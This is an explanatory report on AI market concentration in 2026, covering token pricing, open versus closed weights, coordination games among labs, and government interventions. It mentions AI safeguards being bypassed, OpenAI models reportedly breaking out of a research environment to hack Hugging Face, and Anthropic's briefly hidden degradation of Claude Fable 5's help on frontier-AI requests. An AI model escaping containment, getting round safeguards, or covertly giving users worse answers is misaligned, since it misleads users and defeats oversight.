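# Token monopolies in AI: who favours concentration, whether the parties can coordinate, and what keeps open development viable

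## Who supplies AI tokens, and what a coordination problem is

A token monopoly exists when one supplier, or a few, controls the AI model output that others must buy. The term describes a market position and doesn't imply a legal finding. As of December 2026, no single company holds such a position. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete to sell access to the strongest models, and a larger number of developers publish models that anyone can download. But there are few companies at the top, and the cost of joining them keeps rising. People in and around the industry disagree about whether this concentration is a danger or, for some safety purposes, an advantage. They also disagree about whether companies that would prefer a more open arrangement could reach one together.

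### Tokens, training and weights

A token is a small unit of text or other data, often a word or part of a word, that a language model takes in or produces. Developers sell the use of their models by the token, and usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 when it released the model in November 2026. At those prices, a customer who sends a 10,000-token contract and receives a 2,000-token summary pays 16 cents, half for the input and half for the output.

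Two costs lie behind that price, training and inference. Training creates a model by using software to adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network influence one another, over a huge number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The initial stage alone can occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the trained model to produce tokens, and its cost recurs with every request. Both use compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so answering a hard question now takes more compute than it once did.

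Whoever has a model's weights can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on services it controls or licenses, and sells access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive replies. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. Open source is a stricter standard that also covers things like code, training data and documentation, though experts disagree about exactly which components it requires. The weights matter most for competition because they determine who can supply tokens. Only the developer and its chosen partners can sell tokens from a closed model, whereas many companies can sell them from an open-weight model, and a customer with enough chips can produce its own.

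Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", complicates this division. A closed model can serve as the teacher because customers buy its outputs. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, meaning the highest general capability available at the time. But it can spread frontier abilities quickly, which gives a closed developer a reason to watch its customers. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against distillation in the Fable 5.2 release, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

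### One request through the supply chain

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman, divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, a user asks ChatGPT, the application, for a joke, and ChatGPT passes the request to a model, which was GPT-4 at the time of the article. The model runs in Microsoft's cloud, Azure, whose data centres depend on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. TSMC needs lithography machines to make the chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the smallest ones.

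Suppliers become fewer further down the AI supply chain. Many companies make applications, but only a handful make frontier models. Three firms (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated cloud computing when Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, and estimates from around 2023 put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at 80 to 95 percent. Supply at the bottom of the chain has since tightened. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a projection that AI chips will take 60 percent of the output of TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027, up from 9 percent in 2025. The memory used with those chips comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

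Several companies also work at more than one layer. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and sells applications built on them. Amazon's cloud offers Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and, since 1 December 2026, Amazon's own open-weight model, Ergo, which runs there on Amazon's chips. A company that builds on one of these clouds may be renting from a competitor.

At any layer, a supplier without serious rivals could use its position in several ways, most obviously by raising prices. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. At those rates, the contract summary that costs 16 cents with Fable 5.2 would cost 1.6 cents if both models used the same number of tokens. Many customers will pay more for Fable because it is the stronger model,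 but Ergo's lower price limits how much more Fable's supplier can charge. A sole supplier would face no such limit, and could also charge some customers more than others for the same service.

A supplier can also refuse to serve, or serve some buyers last. During past chip shortages, TSMC put Apple's orders ahead of those for networking and PC chips, as Narechania and Sitaraman recount. In the model layer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned to public access in July 2026 after a temporary suspension, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Whatever the reason for a suspension, a customer whose product depends on one closed model can only wait or switch to another. With downloaded weights, the customer could have kept running the model.

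The third possibility is to withhold the best model. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 widely, through its own platforms and three large clouds, but restricts the related Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. There are good safety arguments for limiting access to a model that excels at finding software vulnerabilities, but a private company still decides who qualifies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski (2026) makes this complaint about a less visible case, in which Anthropic changed how a model behaved without telling users. The company reversed course after researchers objected. Konwinski grants that the people who run these companies are thoughtful, but objects that they assumed the decision was theirs to make.

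### Monopoly, oligopoly and dependence

A monopoly has one seller and no close substitute. An oligopoly has a few sellers, each of which takes the others into account when setting prices. Dependence describes the buyer's situation, so a company can depend on one supplier even in a market with twenty if switching would cost too much. People who warn about token monopolies often mean oligopoly or dependence, and the three problems have different remedies.

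The leading closed suppliers in December 2026 are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT-6) and Google (Gemini 4). Open-weight suppliers are more numerous and more scattered. They include Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba (Qwen) in China, Mistral in France, and Nvidia (Nemotron) in the United States. In its launch announcement for Ergo, Amazon (2026) compared it with several of these open-weight models and with closed models that still led on Amazon's own software tests. Google and OpenAI also publish open-weight models, the Gemma and gpt-oss families, but Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, places these generally behind the Chinese releases and doubts that the supply of competitive open models will last.

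The market for frontier models looks like an oligopoly. In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that the frontier labs (the companies that train the strongest models) will come to resemble today's cloud market. He expects them to release their best models through APIs later than in their own products, partly to prevent distillation. He expects open models to support far more companies, which will compete on price. Garicano and Saa-Requejo are more sceptical about the labs' power. They argue that an API call has none of the network effects that keep people on Facebook, and that customers can switch provider by changing a configuration. They see the labs as squeezed between customers who can leave at once and chip suppliers the labs cannot replace.

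Data from Vercel, whose AI Gateway connects developers to many different models, give their view some support. Among teams that changed model, six in ten also changed lab, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*, which reports on Vercel's November 2026 index. Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway fell from 65 percent in July to about 32 percent, while OpenAI received about 15 percent. A monopolist would be unlikely to lose half its share in a few months. But as Clubic points out, the gateway exists to make switching easy, and its customers are not typical of the market. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* observes that pointing a coding tool at a new model is relatively painless. A hospital or bank that has tested one model for regulated work will switch less readily.

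The closed labs' share also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56 percent of the gateway's tokens in August 2026 but accounted for only 14 percent of estimated spending.

A company that can change its AI model in an afternoon may still be tied to the same cloud provider for years. Some businesses have said that even a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to change cloud provider, according to Narechania and Sitaraman, and providers sometimes charge customers a fee to take their own data out.

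### Why labs might stay closed when openness would suit them

A coordination problem is a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do, so all may end up with a result none prefers. For example, several companies might all do better in a more open market but fail to create one because none controls what the others do.

Each of two equally strong labs must decide whether to release its weights. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that lab.

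| | Lab B releases | Lab B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A releases** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A stays closed** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A closed lab earns income from per-token fees, subscriptions and charges for customisation. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* sets this income against the large sunk cost of training (money the lab cannot get back). If only one lab releases its weights, it gives up much of that income, because any cloud company can then sell the same tokens. Its rival studies the published weights and goes on charging for its own model. If both release, each loses some fees but can build on the other's work and on improvements from outside. The numbers in the table are based on the assumption that this gain outweighs the loss.

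If Lab B releases, Lab A gets 3 by releasing and 4 by staying closed. If B stays closed, A gets 1 by releasing and 2 by staying closed. Staying closed is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both stay closed and get 2 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It is the hardest kind of coordination problem, and it stretches the definition, since B's choice changes A's payoff but never A's best choice. A promise to release would not help, because each lab would gain by breaking it. For both to release, something has to change the payoffs, such as a binding contract, a subsidy or a penalty.

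The problem becomes much milder if mutual release gives each lab 5 instead of 3. If B releases, A now does best to release too (5 against 4), while if B stays closed, A still does best to stay closed (2 against 1). Mutual release and mutual closure are now both stable, and the labs need confidence in each other to reach mutual release. A credible public commitment might be enough. Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies can coordinate is about which of these two games they are playing, and nobody has measured the payoffs.

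Real labs may not value openness in either of these ways. A lab that believes published frontier weights would help terrorists may rank mutual release as the worst outcome, in which case it has no coordination problem to solve. Mutual release could also start a price war that benefits customers at the expense of both labs. Other companies gain from releasing models even if no one else does. According to Lambert, Nvidia publishes open models to support its chip business. Amazon can charge customers for computing when they run Ergo in its cloud.

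### Funding an open model and agreeing on safety

Two separate coordination problems follow from this market, and they involve different people.

The funding problem mostly affects those who buy tokens. Many companies would like a strong open model to exist, as a check on prices and as a fallback if a closed supplier cuts them off. A guest on the Interconnects podcast called open weights an "insurance policy". Few of these companies could pay for such a model alone. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert argues that the cost of training is rising from millions of dollars to billions, and that single companies will increasingly keep their strongest models for products that earn money. He therefore expects companies to share the cost, with each perhaps paying a tenth or even a fiftieth. The difficulty is free riding, which means using a shared good without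 paying towards it. Once the weights are public, a company that contributed nothing can download them too. Lambert suggests that members could receive benefits that non-members lack, such as early access and some say over the design. Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose a similar arrangement among middle-sized countries, for a model one or two steps behind the frontier.

The labs that sell tokens face the safety problem. Each may be willing to test its models for longer, or delay a risky one, if its rivals do the same. A lab that waits alone loses customers to those that do not. Bengio and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which competition drives companies to reduce their precautions step by step. The remedy is an agreement among rivals, but such an agreement has a drawback that successful coordination on funding does not.

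An agreement is easier to reach and check among four companies than among forty, so its members have a reason to keep the group small. If they agree to hold back new models for the same period, they also give up one of the main ways they compete, and customers may wait longer and pay more. A newcomer must then meet standards that the established labs wrote with their own budgets in mind. If the agreement also requires members to monitor their users or withdraw models that prove dangerous, closed labs can comply, but open-weight developers cannot, because they have no way to recall copies of weights they have published. The agreement then excludes open-weight release, even though nobody intended it to restrict competition.

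A successful consortium would also work against a safety agreement, because it would give many more people and companies access to near-frontier weights, including companies that never signed the agreement and have no reason to follow it.

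## Why leading labs keep their strongest models closed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would lose income if they published the weights of their strongest models. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI also warn that publishing some weights would be dangerous. Both reasons favour keeping the weights closed, so a lab's refusal to publish is weak evidence of which mattered more. The commercial reason is easier to establish because it would apply even to a lab with no safety worries.

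### How a closed model earns back its training

A lab pays for training before it sells any tokens, so it must charge more than the cost of inference to recover the money. Suppose, with invented figures, that training costs $1 billion and that the lab charges $40 per million output tokens, of which $20 pays for inference. The lab keeps $20 per million and breaks even after 50 trillion output tokens. If it had published the weights, cloud companies with no training bill could have sold the same tokens for a little over $20. If the lab then had to charge $22, it would keep $2 per million and need to sell 500 trillion tokens to break even.

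A leading lab also has little time to profit from its strongest model before open-weight models catch up. Brand and Lambert (2026) say in *Podcast #21* that the best Chinese open-weight models are four to six months behind the closed frontier, and that American ones have usually been eight or nine months behind. Once an open-weight model is good enough for a customer's needs, that customer can pay less. A lab that published its own weights would give up even those months. Some developers that do publish their weights now delay the release briefly. Moonshot AI, for example, planned about two weeks of exclusive access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights.

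A head start is worth most where customers will pay a lot for a small improvement. In an Interconnects essay on open and closed models, Lambert argues that coding agents (programs in which a model writes and runs software over many steps) are the first large market of this kind. He thinks people who rely on them for work will keep buying the best one available, and says he would pay $2,000 a month himself. High wages make this plausible. If a stronger model saves a programmer five more hours a month, and each hour costs the employer $100, the employer gains by paying less than $500 extra a month for it.

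### Why the best models may reach the API last

Lambert expects that within five to ten years it will be clear that labs are holding their best models back from their APIs. Part of his argument is about chips. If, for example, an hour of chip time earns a lab $6 from selling tokens to a start-up through the API and $10 from using them in its own coding product, a lab with idle chips would serve both. When every chip is busy, each hour given to the start-up costs the lab $4. The lab's own researchers want chips too. Lambert wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI now focus mostly on internal uses, such as automating AI research, and on customers who spend billions of dollars.

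Distillation gives labs another reason for delay, since a competitor can collect training examples in bulk through an API. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' tests and safeguards, lists distillation attempts among the targets of the company's automated filters. Publishing the weights would make such filters pointless, because a competitor could generate as many examples as it liked on its own machines without being seen.

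Labs can also gain by developing the model and the product together. Customers buy a combination of weights, tools, servers and a "harness", the software that feeds the model its task and carries out its actions. A closed lab can adjust all of these to fit one another, while the developer of an open model has to make it work in many settings that others control. Lambert compares the result to Apple's integrated products. But this advantage also weakens the case for keeping the weights secret, because if much of the value lies in the combination, a competitor who downloads the weights gets only part of it.

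Lambert is an outsider who inferred his forecast from the labs' incentives, and Anthropic's main releases don't yet support it. The company sold Fable 5.2 by the token from the day it launched. More recently, in November, Lambert observed that companies hosting open-weight models struggle to get enough chips, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI buy so many, and that these hosts therefore face little pressure to cut their margins. If a lab published its weights in such a market, the price might not fall as far as the $22 in the arithmetic above, at least until chips became easier to get.

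### What a lab gives up when it publishes weights

The safety case for keeping weights closed starts with the fact that some safeguards run outside the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 runs with additional classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, without some of those safeguards, only to selected partners. Publishing Fable 5's weights would also make Mythos 5 public.

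A developer can train refusals into a model's weights, and these survive publication, but anyone with the weights can train them out again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes this point in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and adds that users can share copies and run them on private systems beyond anyone's control. Two services that Brand and Lambert discussed in October already sell API access to models altered in this way, so users don't need to know how to make the change.

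Closed labs can also watch how people use their models. A lab that sees an account probing for help with an attack can close the account and use what it learned to improve its filters. Nobody collects records of use when an attacker runs a downloaded model at home. A lab can also withdraw a closed model, which is why public access to Fable 5 could stop for a time in the summer of 2026.

A lab can't take back a model once it has published it, which matters even to someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely. Testers may have missed something, or users may make the model more dangerous with further training and new tools. If the lab keeps the model closed, it can still publish it a year later, once researchers understand it better. The lab has more reason to wait when it is less certain what the model can do.

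Advocates of closed models have their strongest argument in biology. Software companies can often write and distribute a fix within days, but protecting a population from a new pathogen requires developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine or drug, then delivering it to millions of people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says this takes several years at best, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. If a model could help someone create a pandemic pathogen quickly, giving defenders the same model would not make up for that delay.

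Anthropic's own tests suggest that this worry already applies to existing models. The company treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new ones, but this was much less clear than for earlier models, and it concluded that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and it covers only capability, which is one of several things an attacker needs.

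*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay about open models, argues that nearly all the defences Amodei has proposed depend on attackers not having the weights. If open models follow the frontier by six to twelve months, a careful lab's precautions protect the public for about that long. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that escape human control, since a developer can't shut down copies it doesn't run. But if someone else will publish an equivalent model within months, a lab that stays closed gains only those months, which may help a lot with repairing software but very little with developing vaccines.

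### Amodei's case against a ban

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in a company statement on 27 July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had just come close to American frontier performance, and US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic had also become the most prominent company not to sign an industry letter defending open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

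He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not address his main fears. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. Such a government could train its model in secret and never publish it. His second fear is that powerful models will help people carry out cyber or biological attacks, or will behave in ways their developers did not intend. He thought that open weights increase this risk, but that the attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American companies. He acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal.

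Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. He argues that China can't make enough chips itself to overtake American models. He also wants measures against industrial-scale distillation, which takes far less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier. He would require any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested before release for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks, which arise from a model's own unintended behaviour. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The testing would have to be global to work, and Amodei thinks China might agree to part of it because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

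The restrictions on chips and distillation would slow the developers of the strongest open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, and so would help Anthropic commercially. Critics make this accusation in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, and also argue that chip controls encourage China to build up its own chip industry and that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the measures mistaken, but it means we can infer little about the company's motives from its support for them.

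Amodei says that the risk of open models should be judged by tests, not prior assumptions. If regulators barred models that failed from release, mandatory testing could end open publication at the frontier without banning open weights, even with the same pass mark for everyone. After a failure, a closed lab can put more filters around its model and try again, while an open developer has to make the weights themselves safe. That is much harder, although Amodei points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that may help.

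### The August exchange with Gavin Baker

A harsher account of Anthropic's aims circulated in August. The investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic denies that Amodei said anything like this, and Sasha de Marigny, its chief brand and communications officer, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and a former AI adviser to President Trump, noted that Amodei had not addressed the alleged remark directly. Baker later thanked someone else in the online exchange for "setting the record straight", but maintained that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard versions of the story and believed it. Their belief may reflect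 Anthropic's reputation, but it isn't evidence that Amodei made the remark.

Amodei replied on X on 15 August that AI is "structurally" a technology that tends to concentrate power, for reasons unrelated to regulation. He attributed this to scaling laws, the pattern in which models improve as developers use more resources to build them. In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) reads the post as a concession. But Kahn reports that Amodei also said a tendency towards concentration is very different from a future with only one or a few companies.

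Amodei thinks open weights help somewhat but mainly shift power towards whoever has the most chips. Anyone can download a free model, but a company with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of it than a company with 100. He expects the main beneficiaries to be roughly the same frontier labs, perhaps joined by hardware providers, though that prediction needs testing against the market. He thinks fair institutions should limit the labs' power, and says good rules would leave room for open weights. Sacks, who regards Anthropic's proposals as regulatory capture, answered that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

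They disagree about how much keeping weights closed contributes to the concentration. If Amodei is right, publishing frontier weights would spread power only a little, and society would accept the risks of publication for a small benefit. If access to weights matters more than he thinks, the labs' decision to stay closed is one cause of the concentration he describes.

### Testing the warnings on cybersecurity

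In 2026 an open-weight model came close to matching the hacking abilities of a closed model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. This makes cybersecurity the best available test of the safety argument for keeping models closed.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company was most worried that the model could find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and combine those into a complete operation. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model, and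 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told the newsletter Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up in finding bugs, after which ransomware gangs could use them without leaving traces for the police. Platformer sought out such views for its article *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* partly because critics often dismiss labs' warnings as marketing.

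Stamos was roughly right about the timing. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. Also in June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to restrict these abilities to trusted users. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under a licence with few restrictions, less than five months after the Mythos announcement (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

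Z.ai also cited safety in defending the release. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, it argued that small security teams and open-source maintainers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model partners should not control them.

How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos depends on the test. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. When the security company Irregular tested it on 13 longer operations in simulated networks, it completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

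Tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards gave clearer results. The model refused none of Irregular's offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques that failed against Claude bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but Irregular's results also suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak.

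A rush of disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". They revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, a platform where programmers store and manage code. These disclosures can't simply be counted as harm from open weights, because defenders can repair a flaw once it is disclosed, and Lambert guessed, with little confidence, that closed models had found most of the flaws. He also drew no strong conclusion from a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, since that industry has a long history of hacks.

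In April, Lambert rejected the general alarm about open weights in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, though he granted that a Mythos-level open model was a harder case than earlier ones. In early October he went further and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos's weights had been open in April. By 30 October he still largely stood by that view but was "nervous about it" and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. He gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability, and now expected expensive, forced changes in how companies maintain software.

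Lambert's main reason for doubting a catastrophe is still that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to lure victims to a malicious website. Many criminals also have established businesses that use other methods, and little reason to switch just because a new tool exists. Lambert expects well-funded companies to adopt open models for defence faster than most attackers adopt them for offence. As of 14 November, he knew of no major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model, but he called one "a matter of when, not if".

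There was no known disaster in the roughly eleven weeks after the weights were released. That counts against the most alarming forecasts, in which criminals with a model like Mythos would quickly cripple essential systems, but it is much weaker evidence about rarer events. If disasters struck at random, the chance of seeing none in eleven weeks would be about 8 percent at an average of one a month and about 80 percent at one a year. Even these figures assume, perhaps wrongly, that attackers were ready to use the model on the first day and that investigators would recognise its part in an attack. Lambert thinks that hostile states have probably used such models to steal information secretly, and an attacker who runs downloaded weights leaves no record with the developer.

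The record of GLM-5.3 also does not show what would have happened if Mythos's weights had become public in April. By September, participants in Project Glasswing had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The flaws still had to be fixed, but defenders had months to start. If the autumn was calmer than Wiblin feared, the delay may be one reason. Supporters of restricted release and people who think the danger was exaggerated would both have predicted roughly what happened.

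Closed models have caused trouble of their own. Kahn reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an attack that users of a closed model started by accident. Safeguards prevented other closed models from helping with the defence, and an open-weight model helped instead. An assessment of closed models has to include the harm done when filters hinder defenders because they can't distinguish them from attackers.

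On this evidence, waiting some months to publish a model with new hacking abilities is easier to justify than never publishing it. The evidence has little bearing on biology, where defenders could not distribute a fix in a few months.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic adopted a safeguard that served both its commercial interests and its stated safety aims, the change in model behaviour to which Konwinski objected. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card that the model would give less effective help with requests that appeared to concern the development of frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Fable 5 told users when it passed a cybersecurity or biology request to a weaker model. With requests about frontier model development, it would continue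 to answer, and the limits would "not be visible to the user", as Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods Anthropic had in mind for limiting the model. Anthropic could alter the user's request before the model received it. It could also use steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction, or light additional training that changes only a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

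The company cited safety, saying it worried that Claude would speed up work on powerful systems by developers without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to break those terms. A hidden barrier is attractive because a competitor who receives a refusal can rephrase the request or switch to another model.

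It also meant that a researcher whom the filter flagged by mistake could receive poor advice, act on it and never learn why an experiment had failed. Goldman (2026) collected reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. The frontier would therefore keep advancing, and the gap between Anthropic and everyone else would grow.

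Howard's objection is the hardest to answer. A company that limits others' work but not its own seems to want mainly to stay ahead, rather than to slow the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic could reply, perhaps sincerely, that it trusts its own precautions more than its competitors', but any lab could say the same. The restricted release of Mythos Preview is better evidence of a safety motive because Anthropic gave up sales, although a company short of chips loses less by turning customers away.

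Anthropic dropped the hidden part of the policy within about two days but kept the restriction itself. It apologised, told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and arranged for flagged requests to go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wrote that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether. Mowshowitz disagreed in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calling the secrecy a serious mistake but defending Anthropic's right not to help others build frontier models, even if part of its reason was competitive. Anthropic also warned that its filters might flag more innocent requests while it refined them, though people who make those requests can now see that a weaker model answered and take the question elsewhere.

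## Why governments may prefer a few suppliers

Governments may favour a concentrated AI industry because officials can inspect a few large suppliers more easily than many small ones, and can more easily stop them from serving foreigners. A strong domestic lab can also equip the armed forces and compete abroad for the country. But a government that relies on few suppliers has less bargaining power and fewer alternatives when one fails. Both the advantages and the drawbacks became visible in June 2026 when, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

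### What a government gains and gives up

Suppose a team of government testers needs a month for each model. It could keep up with three labs that each release four models a year, but thirty such labs would produce ten times as many models as it could test. Large labs can also help with the testing. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government early access to new models, staff to work alongside official evaluators and a significant amount of compute for testing. A start-up could hardly match that offer. But a government that accepts it is using the company's own staff and compute to inspect the company, which makes independent judgement harder.

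Armed forces gain if a few well-guarded companies hold the strongest model weights, because foreign spies then have fewer places to steal them from. But concentration doesn't guarantee that the military can use the models as it likes. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Trump could drop Anthropic because other labs sold comparable models. With only one supplier, he would have had to accept its terms or force it to change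 them.

Governments may also want a national champion, a company they support to compete internationally. The US government also has the stock market to consider. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* points out that AI companies have driven much of the market's rise under Trump, so cheap foreign models that hurt the big labs could also hurt share prices. Backing a champion makes a country less resilient, since any fault, strike or legal dispute at that company then affects everyone who relies on it.

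### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The directive applied worldwide, including to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

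Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases of frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

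Lawyers call this kind of order an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent them fairly regularly to American chip companies about specific customers in China. It had never sent one this broad.

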